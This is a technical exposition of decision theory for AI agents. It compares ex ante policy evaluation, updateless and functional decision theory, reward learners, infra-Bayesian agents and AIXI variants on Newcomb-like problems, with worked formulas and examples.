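For each policy π, a policy-dependent environment determines a probability distribution P_π over complete histories h = a_1 e_1 … a_m e_m. The policy's ex ante value is its expected total utility:

U(π) = Σ_h P_π(h) · ( u(e_1) + … + u(e_m) )

The ex ante optimal policy is the one that maximizes U. Its actions can still depend on what the agent observes, but the agent doesn't compare policies again after an observation, so histories it now knows did not happen still count in the sum.

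In a dualistic environment this makes no difference. Changing what a policy does after one history affects only what follows that history, not the probability of reaching it. So the action that is best when chosen in advance is also best once the history has occurred, and working backwards from the last step finds the ex ante optimal policy, as it did in the umbrella example.

In a policy-dependent environment, changing the action a policy takes at one history can alter the probability of reaching that history, or the utility in histories that never pass through it. An agent that considers only what can still happen ignores these effects.

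### Newcomb's problem with looking

The difference shows in Newcomb's problem with looking, where the agent may look into the opaque box at no cost before it chooses. The agent has six possible policies. The first three columns of figures below give each policy's value under the sequential theories, in the model of Everitt and colleagues with a 1% error rate.

The last column comes from a policy-dependent version in which the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent will look, she predicts what it would do if it saw a full box. If it won't look, she predicts the choice it will make without looking. She fills the box if she predicts one-boxing. Her predictions are again wrong 1% of the time.

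| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look, one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Look, one-box only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 | 990,010 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 | 10,010 |

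SAEDT values looking and then one-boxing at 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000, because looking leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5, and once the agent has seen inside the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. SPEDT also conditions on the plan to one-box, which raises the probability of a full box to 0.99 and the value to 990,000.

No time-consistent agent carries out that plan, because once it sees a full box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing only $1,000,000. Agents following any of the three theories take both boxes after looking, whatever they see. The evidential agents foresee this, so they refuse to look and would even pay to avoid looking. Under SAEDT, not looking and one-boxing is worth $489,000 more than looking and two-boxing, and under SPEDT it is worth $979,000 more. The causal agent takes both boxes either way, so it is indifferent between looking and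 not looking.

An agent that keeps to its plan has no reason to avoid the information. Its best policy is to look in the opaque box, take only that box if it is full, and take both if it is empty. This earns $10 more on average than one-boxing without looking, because in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, the agent sees that the box is empty and collects the $1,000.

The advantage of choosing a policy in advance depends on a predictor who responds to what the agent would do. The hidden-state model cannot represent such a predictor, so a modeller who wants ex ante values must specify how the predictor responds to every policy, including policies that mix one-boxing and two-boxing.

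### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem with looking, an agent that keeps to its plan at least leaves with a million dollars. In counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to an agent that would have paid, it may leave with a loss. If her predictions are perfect, the ex ante values are

U(pay) = 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

U(refuse) = 0

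Paying is better even if she is much less accurate than that. If she is right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so q only has to exceed 0.505.

Once the coin has landed tails, however, the agent loses $100 by paying, and no later percept makes up for the loss, so SAEDT, SPEDT and SCDT all refuse.

The case for paying is that the agent would have agreed to it before the toss. At that point, an agent that expects to refuse would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forces it to pay. An agent that keeps to its plan gets the same benefit without the device. Over many tosses, agents that pay average $4,950 a toss, while agents that refuse get nothing. Someone who programs the agent before the toss and wants it to end up rich would program it to pay.

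The case for refusing is that the agent now knows how the coin landed, which it did not know then. The $10,000 was available only if events had gone differently, and paying now will not bring it about. One can accept that it was useful to be an agent that pays and still deny that paying is rational now, just as two-boxers accept that Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxers. The point about many tosses doesn't settle this either, because the disputed case is a single toss, whereas an agent that meets the predictor repeatedly can have an ordinary reason to build a reputation.

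Refusers can also ask how far in advance the agent should evaluate its policies. Suppose a second predictor pays $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay the first, and the agent initially thinks it equally likely to meet either one. If it evaluates policies at that point, paying the first predictor is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so it should refuse. If it evaluates them after learning that it faces the first predictor, but before the toss, it should pay. "Choose in advance" is therefore incomplete without a starting point, and using the earliest possible one makes the answer depend on a prior over predictors that the agent may never meet.

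Causal theorists face a further version of this difficulty. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a Newcomb predictor who relies on the agent's genes. After the agent is born, committing to one-box can't affect the box's contents, so a causal evaluation favours two-boxing. A causal evaluation can favour one-boxing if we imagine intervening on the genes before birth. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by conditioning on the policy, which makes their ex ante value evidential.

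### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory makes choosing in advance a general rule. The agent always follows the policy that is best according to its prior, and never re-evaluates policies in light of what it observes. It therefore pays in counterfactual mugging. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, adds an account of what depends on the policy. The agent considers what would follow if its decision algorithm, the procedure that computes its choices, gave a certain output. Cooper and colleagues describe this roughly as choosing a logical fact about what the agent decides, which affects both the agent's act and the prediction of it.

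The formula for U doesn't specify what depends on the policy, so the modeller must decide. According to functional decision theory, the probability of infection in the toxoplasmosis problem should vary with π only if something connected with the infection computes the agent's algorithm. The parasite doesn't, so the probability stays fixed and the agent pets the kitten. Newcomb's predictor runs the algorithm, or something close to it, so the agent one-boxes. Everitt and colleagues count both choices as winning, and neither causal nor evidential decision theory makes both.

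Turning this into a definition is harder. If an algorithm outputs "one-box" on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it output "two-box" means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood. The five-and-ten problem showed that such reasoning can go badly wrong. It is also unclear when two computations count as the same. An exact copy clearly counts, but a predictor may use a rough psychological theory, and a twin may reason similarly without running the same program.

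Everitt and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet explicitly formalized timeless decision theory (a forerunner of functional decision theory) or updateless decision theory. Part of the problem remained in 2023, when Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer wrote in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, to their knowledge, the literature had no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that Newcomb-like problems require. Their agents learn to make such choices from experience and generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, but they are guaranteed to behave reasonably only in the limit.

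So the ex ante rule is exact when P_π is given. The unsolved part of updateless and functional decision theory is how an agent could work out P_π for itself.

### What reward learners converge to

An agent might avoid this problem by learning from rewards. Bell and colleagues study what happens when ordinary reinforcement learning is applied to environments that respond to the policy. They define a Newcomblike decision process as a tuple

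⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

Here S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions. T(s, a, π) gives the next state at random, and R(s, a, s′, π) gives a bounded random reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and reduces the weight of later rewards. If T and R ignored π, this would be a Markov decision process. The policy may randomize, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. An optimal policy maximizes

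E[ Σ_i γ^i · R(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, π) ]

This is again the ex ante value, but with discounting instead of a fixed lifetime. The best policy can depend on where the agent starts, unlike in a Markov decision process.

A value-based learner instead estimates how much reward follows each action in each state, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected reward from taking a in s when the agent otherwise follows π and the environment responds to π. A policy π is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability in a state maximizes q_π there. In other words, if the environment still responds to π, no single action would do better than the ones π takes.

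Bell and colleagues prove that if the learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If some other action gave more reward under the limiting policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from that policy.

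Their version of Newcomb's problem shows what this costs. Let p be the probability of one-boxing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, a full box holds 10, and two-boxing adds 5. The expected rewards of the two actions are

q(one-box) = 10p

q(two-box) = 10p + 5

A policy that one-boxes with probability p has an expected reward of p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always one-box, which yields 10. But at every value of p, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time observes an average reward of about 9 from one-boxing and 14 from two-boxing, so it starts to two-box more often. Both averages then fall, but the gap between them stays at 5. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which yields 5.

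A learner that stops exploring early could keep one-boxing, because it would never learn that two-boxing pays more. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker condition that all the actions the limiting policy takes must be equally good. Even this condition can exclude the best policy. In one of their examples, the learner takes the first of two actions with probability p. Both actions lose 100 · (p − 1/2)², and the first also gains 1. The best value of p is 0.505, but the first action is better by 1 at that point, so the learner cannot stay there.

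Some learners find the best policy. In a variant of Death in Damascus, the agent receives 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The ratifiable policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, is also optimal. Bell and colleagues ran a softmax learner, which takes better-rated actions more often and gradually reduces its randomness. It converged reliably to this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

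A ratifiable policy exists whenever T and R are continuous in the policy, but learners may still fail to reach it. In the original Death in Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for occasional random exploration never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. They conjecture the same for a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, in which a loss gives a reward of −10 and a win gives 1. In the five runs they plot, the exploring learner switches between actions in longer and longer cycles.

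These failures come from assigning values to single actions. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work had the learner assign values to policies instead, and usually found that the learner converges to the best policy among those it considers. But there can be too many policies to handle easily. With two actions and twenty possible histories, there are already 2^20 deterministic policies, which is more than a million.

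### Can a causal agent endorse the plan?

Ratifiability is also a natural standard for a causal agent, which takes the prediction as given when it evaluates an action. One-boxing fails this standard. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the agent could accept one-boxing after changing only its self-locating beliefs (its beliefs about which of several possible copies it is or which position it occupies).

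Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. With a probability of 0.5 for each, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

A purely causal agent then takes one box.

The right probabilities are less obvious when the predictor is correct only 75% of the time. She might toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. The agent then exists once on heads and twice on tails. On one view, it should still give tails a probability of 1/2, so it is the simulation with probability 1/4. On another view, generalised thirding, the probability of each position is proportional to the expected number of times the agent occupies it. The three positions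 here are equally frequent, so the agent is the simulation with probability 1/3. Either probability is more than high enough to justify one-boxing here. But generalised thirding also has a general result: if the environment depends on the policy only through exact copies of the agent, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal agent with these beliefs.

The same reasoning can support paying in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that on heads the predictor simulates an agent that has been told "tails", and that on tails she asks the real agent to pay. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be either one, so it has not learned how the coin landed. Paying gains 10,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses 100 if it is real. The average is 4,950, the same as the ex ante value.

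But not every predictor runs simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow part of the environment to respond to the policy π through any dependence function F(π), and ask when suitable beliefs exist. Their answer depends on F:

- If F is a polynomial that one can write with only non-negative coefficients, a fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly.
- If F is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original.
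- If F is differentiable, the agent can use beliefs that reproduce how F responds to small changes in its policy, with or without a story about simulations. The ex ante optimal policy is then ratifiable.

The polynomial condition excludes some simple functions. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing. She always fills it for an agent that mixes evenly and never for an agent that doesn't mix. A predictor who sees only a fixed number of simulated choices cannot do this. An evenly mixing agent sometimes makes the same choice in every simulation, and she then has to leave the box empty, as she would for an agent that never mixes. The third approach still works, because the function is differentiable.

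The beliefs make the best policy acceptable, but they don't exclude bad ones. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea decides once, and Theodora decides twice without remembering her first decision. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

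F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea would then assign probability 1/7 to being real, and her ex ante value would be 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability 0.88, worth about 2.19. Of all her policies, the third has the highest value and the second has the lowest. The worst policy can be ratifiable because the test only checks that no small shift towards any action would raise the ex ante value at first order, which can also be true at a minimum.

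There are also problems that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can solve. Cooper and colleagues require the agent to give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, to think that its choice makes that copy more likely to choose the same way, and to give no probability to positions that cannot occur. They prove that, for some discontinuous dependence function, no such beliefs make the only ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. Their positive results also assume that random choices at different times are independent once the policies are fixed, and they show that they cannot drop this assumption.

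To have a reason to one-box, a causal agent must believe that it might be the prediction, even if the predictor studies a brain scan and simulates nobody. Cooper and colleagues suggest justifying this belief on the grounds that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to behave as it does. Someone who rejects that suggestion has no causal reason to one-box.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

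Self-locating beliefs help an agent that knows how its environment responds to its policy. Infra-Bayesian agents are designed for cases where they don't know this and have no good basis for a prior. They hold a set of probability distributions and judge each policy by how well it does under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

Aryal and colleagues implemented such an agent for problems without changing states. Each member of its set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value. For a return f, which assigns a total reward to each history, the value is λ · E_μ[f] + b. Write Ψ(π) for the set that goes with policy π. The agent then chooses from a list of candidate policies the one with the highest

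min over (λμ, b) in Ψ(π) of ( λ · E_μ[f] + b )

The term b lets the agent keep counting histories that an observation has ruled out. When the agent observes an event L, it removes from μ the histories that conflict with L and adds their expected return to b. In counterfactual mugging with a single distribution, an agent whose policy is to pay would store 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 in b after seeing tails. The remaining history contributes 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so the total is still 4,950 and the agent would still pay.

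However, the implemented agent then rescales its set so that a return of 0 is again worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1. With a single distribution, this removes b, and the update becomes ordinary Bayesian conditioning, as Aryal and colleagues confirm. If the agent rescaled separately for each policy and then chose again, it would value paying at −100 and refuse, though Aryal and colleagues did not test this case. Storing the value of lost histories therefore does not make an agent keep its plan unless the rescaling also preserves the comparison between policies.

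They did test Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is

10 · ( p(2α − 1) + 1 − α ) + (1 − p)

The expected reward in Newcomb's problem rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p if α is below 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it. The best expected reward is 10 with a perfect predictor and 6 with a random one. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policies in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric variant, and a coordination game.

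In the Newcomb result, the infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes because it scores policies instead of actions. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that scored policies would make the same choices. The worst-case rule has no effect on this result because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and no rival distributions to guard against. Aryal and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a success for infra-Bayesian decision theory.

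The worst-case rule makes a difference in their other experiments, where the environment doesn't respond to the policy. In one, the better of two slot machines may carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of environments had this trap, a Bayesian agent that gave the trap a prior probability of only 1% had a median regret (the expected reward lost compared with the best policy) of 609.6, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of environments had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The worst-case rule protects the agent from a badly wrong prior but reduces its reward when the danger is rare. No experiment has yet tested an agent that has to learn how a predictor responds to its policy while guarding against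 the worst case.

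## Universal priors and the decision theory built into AIXI

The value functions so far all assume that the agent is given a model that specifies, for example, how often infected agents pet kittens or how a predictor responds to each policy. An agent without such a model has to start with a prior over possible worlds and learn from its history which one it is in. The most inclusive option is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class.

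A universal prior can be set up in two ways. In AIXI, each hypothesis takes the agent's actions as input and predicts only the percepts. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the whole history, including the actions. Both agents maximize expected reward, but only joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence, so choosing the prior also means choosing a decision theory.

### Two universal mixtures

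Ideally, the class would contain every computable probability distribution and nothing else. But *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Wyeth and Hutter, points out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute a probability distribution and which stop producing predictions at some point.

The class therefore has to allow probabilities that add up to less than 1. A semimeasure ν gives every finite string x a non-negative number, at most 1 for the empty string, such that

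ν(x) ≥ Σ_b ν(xb)

where b runs over the possible next symbols. The number ν(x) is the probability that the sequence starts with x. If ν(x) is 0.5 and the two possible continuations have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, then 0.1 is missing. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that only ever rise. One can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures as ν_1, ν_2 and so on, possibly with repetitions.

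Joint AIXI's prior is a weighted sum of these, applied to whole histories:

ξ_joint(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = Σ_i w_i · ν_i(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t)

The weights w_i are positive and add up to at most 1. The usual choice is 2^(−K(i)), where K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Hypotheses with shorter descriptions thus get more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of mixture in the 1960s for predicting sequences of any sort. Up to a constant factor, the probability it assigns to a sequence is also the probability that a universal computer prints that sequence when coin tosses determine the bits of its program.

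AIXI's prior has the same form, but its hypotheses are dualistic environments:

ξ_AI(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ_i w_i · ν^i(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t)

Here ν^1, ν^2 and so on are all the lower semicomputable environments. They too may lose probability from one percept to the next.

The idea of including the actions is almost as old as AIXI. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests treating them as random variables with a universal distribution and conditioning on them. But Wyeth and Hutter found that people usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

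AIXI and joint AIXI both maximize expected total reward over their lifetime. They use the usual recursive value function, with rewards as utilities and the best available action at every later step. AIXI takes p(e | h a), the probability of the next percept, from ξ_AI, and joint AIXI takes it from ξ_joint.

### How the weights respond to an action

The difference between the agents appears when we write p as an average over hypotheses. For AIXI,

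ξ_AI(e | h a) = Σ_i w_i(h) · ν^i(e | h a)

where w_i(h) is proportional to the prior weight w_i times the probability that environment i gave to the past percepts. It contains no probability of any action. An action can influence the weights only through the percept that follows it.

For joint AIXI,

ξ_joint(e | h a) = Σ_i w_i(h a) · ν_i(e | h a), with w_i(h a) = w_i · ν_i(h a) / ξ_joint(h a)

The factor ν_i(h a) includes the probability that hypothesis i gave to the action a, so a hypothesis gains weight when the agent takes the action it predicted. This is why Wyeth and Hutter count joint AIXI as a kind of SAEDT agent. Their printed formula for w_i(h a) omits the prior weight w_i. This must be a slip, because the previous line of their derivation includes w_i, and the weights do not add up to 1 without it.

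A small example shows the effect. There are two hypotheses, each with prior weight 0.5, and two actions, 1 and 0. The "rich" hypothesis predicts action 1 with probability 0.9 and a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. The "poor" hypothesis predicts action 1 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. If joint AIXI considers action 1, the weight of "rich" becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

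and if it considers action 0, the weight becomes 0.1. (The formula as printed would give 1.8 and 0.2.) AIXI leaves the weight at 0.5.

| Action | Expected reward, joint AIXI | Expected reward, AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Joint AIXI takes action 1, although both hypotheses agree that the action makes no difference. If action 0 also earned a bonus of 0.1, AIXI would take the bonus and joint AIXI would give it up. Causal and evidential agents, respectively, make the same choices in the kitten example.

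Joint AIXI also continues to treat its past actions as evidence. Suppose the reward arrives only after three actions, and each hypothesis predicts every action with the same probability as before. Each time the agent takes action 1, its odds of "rich" are multiplied by 9. After three of these actions the odds are 729 to 1, although the agent has not yet observed anything. AIXI's odds are still even, because it continues to treat its actions as interventions after taking them.

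The evidential effect arises because each hypothesis links the agent's behaviour to its environment. Suppose the prior instead gives weight 0.25 to each of the four combinations of the two action probabilities and the two rewards. Taking action 1 then gives no evidence about the reward, and joint AIXI also expects 0.5 from each action. Wyeth and Hutter prove a general version of this result for priors over whole histories that pair every policy with every environment. If each pair's weight is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight, conditioning on the actions recovers AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. AIXI therefore follows from assuming at the start that the agent's policy and its environment are independent.

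AIXI can learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem even though it updates causally. Suppose it plays many rounds and considers only two environments. In the first, a coin toss decides each round whether the opaque box is full. The second is the dualistic version of Newcomb's problem with the evidential probabilities built in, so the million follows one-boxing with probability 0.99 and two-boxing with probability 0.01. Whichever action the agent takes, each correct prediction multiplies the odds of the second environment against the first by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. One-boxing is better once these odds exceed 1,000/979,000, or about 1 in 979. Even if they start at one in a million, eleven correct predictions are enough.

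Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss this case, but the result follows from the update rule. Because its hypotheses are dualistic, AIXI can't distinguish a good predictor from a machine that fills the box in response to the choice. SCDT couldn't either once we had merged the hidden states.

### What joint AIXI can learn

Joint AIXI relies on its prior converging on the truth, but it has less assurance of this than AIXI does. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that his mixture learns to predict any sequence drawn from a computable distribution. Even if the percepts come from such a distribution given the actions, the actions do not, because joint AIXI chooses them by maximizing a value that its own hypotheses cannot compute. The process that generates the whole history is therefore outside the agent's prior, which means the prior lacks a grain of truth.

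Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about such actions, so they assume an adversary chooses them and ask whether the mixture still learns to predict the percepts.

In their simplest environment, actions and rewards are both 0 or 1, and each reward equals the action just taken. Predicting the rewards means predicting every second bit of a sequence in which each of these bits copies the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. Hutter posed this problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) and remarked that any child would soon spot the pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn this pattern.

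The adversary exploits the fact that estimates of the mixture approach it from below. It picks a number n, starts with the empty string and tracks the estimates as they rise. When the estimate for one of the string's two one-bit continuations exceeds 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each step uses up at least 2^(−n) of the probability, so the process must stop. It leaves a string z whose two continuations each have probability at most 2^(−n).

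But z is fairly probable, because it can be reconstructed from n, which has a short description. For n = 50, the continuations have a total probability of at most 2^(−49), while z has a probability of roughly 2^(−11), apart from constant factors. So nearly all the weight on z belongs to programs that print z and then nothing more. The adversary concatenates such strings, with n growing fast enough, and uses the result as the sequence of actions. The mixture then repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to there being no next percept.

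The probability of the correct reward therefore does not converge to 1 but keeps falling short by at least some fixed margin. The probability of the whole run of correct rewards is the product of these individual probabilities, so it tends to 0. AIXI's mixture contains the copying environment, so the probability it assigns to this run never drops below that environment's prior weight.

Joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's. One mixture dominates another if there is a constant c > 0 such that it always assigns at least c times the probability that the other does. Its predictions can then be less accurate than the other's by only a limited amount. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

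The failure is milder than it sounds. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant. What goes wrong is that the mixture keeps expecting the sequence to end. This suggests an easy repair, which is to rescale the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1:

ξ_norm(b | x) = ξ_joint(b | x) / Σ_c ξ_joint(c | x)

With this change, the mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the adversary chooses, as long as the history continues forever. The proof uses the fact that a computer can cut off any program as soon as it prints a bit that breaks a computable pattern. The programs that break the pattern at a given step then have about as much weight as those that print a single finite string and halt, which is negligible compared with the weight of the programs that print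 the actual sequence.

The theorem covers only deterministic environments, which excludes many simple ones, such as a slot machine that pays with probability 0.75. Nobody has extended it to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think such an extension is unlikely. The theorem also does not establish how quickly the agent learns. It concerns only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so the agent may still be wrong about what other actions would lead to.

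The negative result is also limited, because joint AIXI may never produce the adversary's sequence. That sequence is necessarily incomputable and is built to exploit the mixture's weak points one after another, whereas joint AIXI chooses its actions for their expected reward. In the copying environment, for example, an agent that learned to take action 1 every time would produce a computable history. So nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments, with or without normalization. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove formally that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but for joint AIXI they have proved only that its predictor fails on some inputs.

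### A mixture between the two

Joint AIXI mixes its hypotheses first and then conditions on the actions. Wyeth and Hutter also consider the reverse order. Take each hypothesis ν_i about whole histories, discard its predictions about actions, and keep its predictions about percepts:

env(ν_i)(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Π_{k=1…t} ν_i(e_k | h_k a_k)

where h_k is the history before step k. Then mix the results:

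ξ_mid(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ_i w_i · env(ν_i)(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t)

In the example with the rich and poor hypotheses, this mixture agrees with AIXI. The action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 drop out before the mixing, and each action has an expected reward of 0.5.

The mixture ξ_mid still allows evidential reasoning, because ξ_joint is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and is therefore one of its hypotheses. Under that hypothesis, actions count as evidence about the world. AIXI's mixture, combined with an arbitrary computable policy, is also one of the hypotheses, so ξ_mid dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's.

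Wyeth and Hutter comment that ξ_mid gives some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory but evaluates them by causal standards. A hypothesis that treats actions as evidence gains weight for predicting percepts well, but not for predicting the agent's actions. If its evidential reasoning leads to better predictions, it will come to dominate the agent's expectations.

They present this only as an aside and have not studied an agent that uses the mixture. The definition is also incomplete, because env(ν_i) is undefined after any action to which the hypothesis ν_i gives probability zero, as in the hidden-state models. And the conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable semimeasure need not be lower semicomputable, so ξ_mid may be harder to approximate than either of the other two.

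### Priors that justify almost any behaviour

A universal prior depends on which universal computer is used to measure program length. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the computer changes both the Kolmogorov complexity of a string and the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with two constructions.

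The indifference prior applies to an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. It is defined by a universal computer that reads m extra random bits before each program and flips the agent's action k if bit k is 1. The program therefore receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. The percepts don't depend on the agent's choices, so every policy is optimal.

The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it makes one arbitrary policy look best. Choose any computable policy π. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. For a small number ε, the new prior is

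ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their weights, which remain 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If we scale values to lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So the agent sticks to π as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.01, it will not leave a policy it expects to be worth 0.02, even if another policy would in fact earn close to 1.

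This also undermines the argument that AIXI would learn to one-box, which worked because either choice tested both environments. A third environment could pay the same as the second while the agent two-boxes, but pay nothing ever again once it one-boxes. If the third environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of the second, and we ignore the coin toss, one-boxing is worth 990,000/1,001, or about $989 a round, while two-boxing is worth $11,000. The agent therefore keeps two-boxing and never learns whether it is in the second environment or the third.

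If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy π there is a universal prior under which π is the only optimal policy, at least on the histories π can reach. A statement about what AIXI does in a decision problem is therefore incomplete unless it specifies AIXI's prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. He pairs each environment with a modified copy that punishes any departure from π, and gives the copy most of the weight.

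To exclude such priors as unnatural, Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the new computer and a standard one can each simulate the other with a short program. This requirement still admits priors with a simple dogma. Simulating the standard computer on the dogmatic one takes only about −log₂ ε bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The program for the reverse simulation needs to describe little more than π and ε, so it is short when the dogma is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which computer should count as standard. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* calls the search for natural universal computers the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

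The usual claims that AIXI is optimal don't help either. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival, some environment gives high reward to the policy and low reward to the rival once their actions differ. AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. But with a suitable choice of that prior, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

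The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little. It learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what rewards other policies would have earned. More exploration can overcome a bad prior, but an agent that explores enough to do this will also try actions it believes to be disastrous. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that explores at random at a fixed rate and estimates the value of actions directly, without modelling its environment. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's settings can be chosen so that it eventually comes as close to optimal as desired. They cite an earlier theorem showing that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee this in every computable environment.

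### Incomputability and histories that end

No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter (2009) describes as only asymptotically computable. His scaled-down version, AIXItl, does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most time t per step, but it is still impractical because it needs time on the order of t · 2^l.

The incomputability also restricts what AIXI can believe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its prior. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI, such as a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and the theorems about what AIXI learns do not apply to such an environment.

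The usual value function treats the probability that semimeasures lose as the chance that the agent dies. It adds up the rewards received and gives nothing after the history ends. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter contrast this with another reading, in which the loss may only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know how to distribute the remaining probability.

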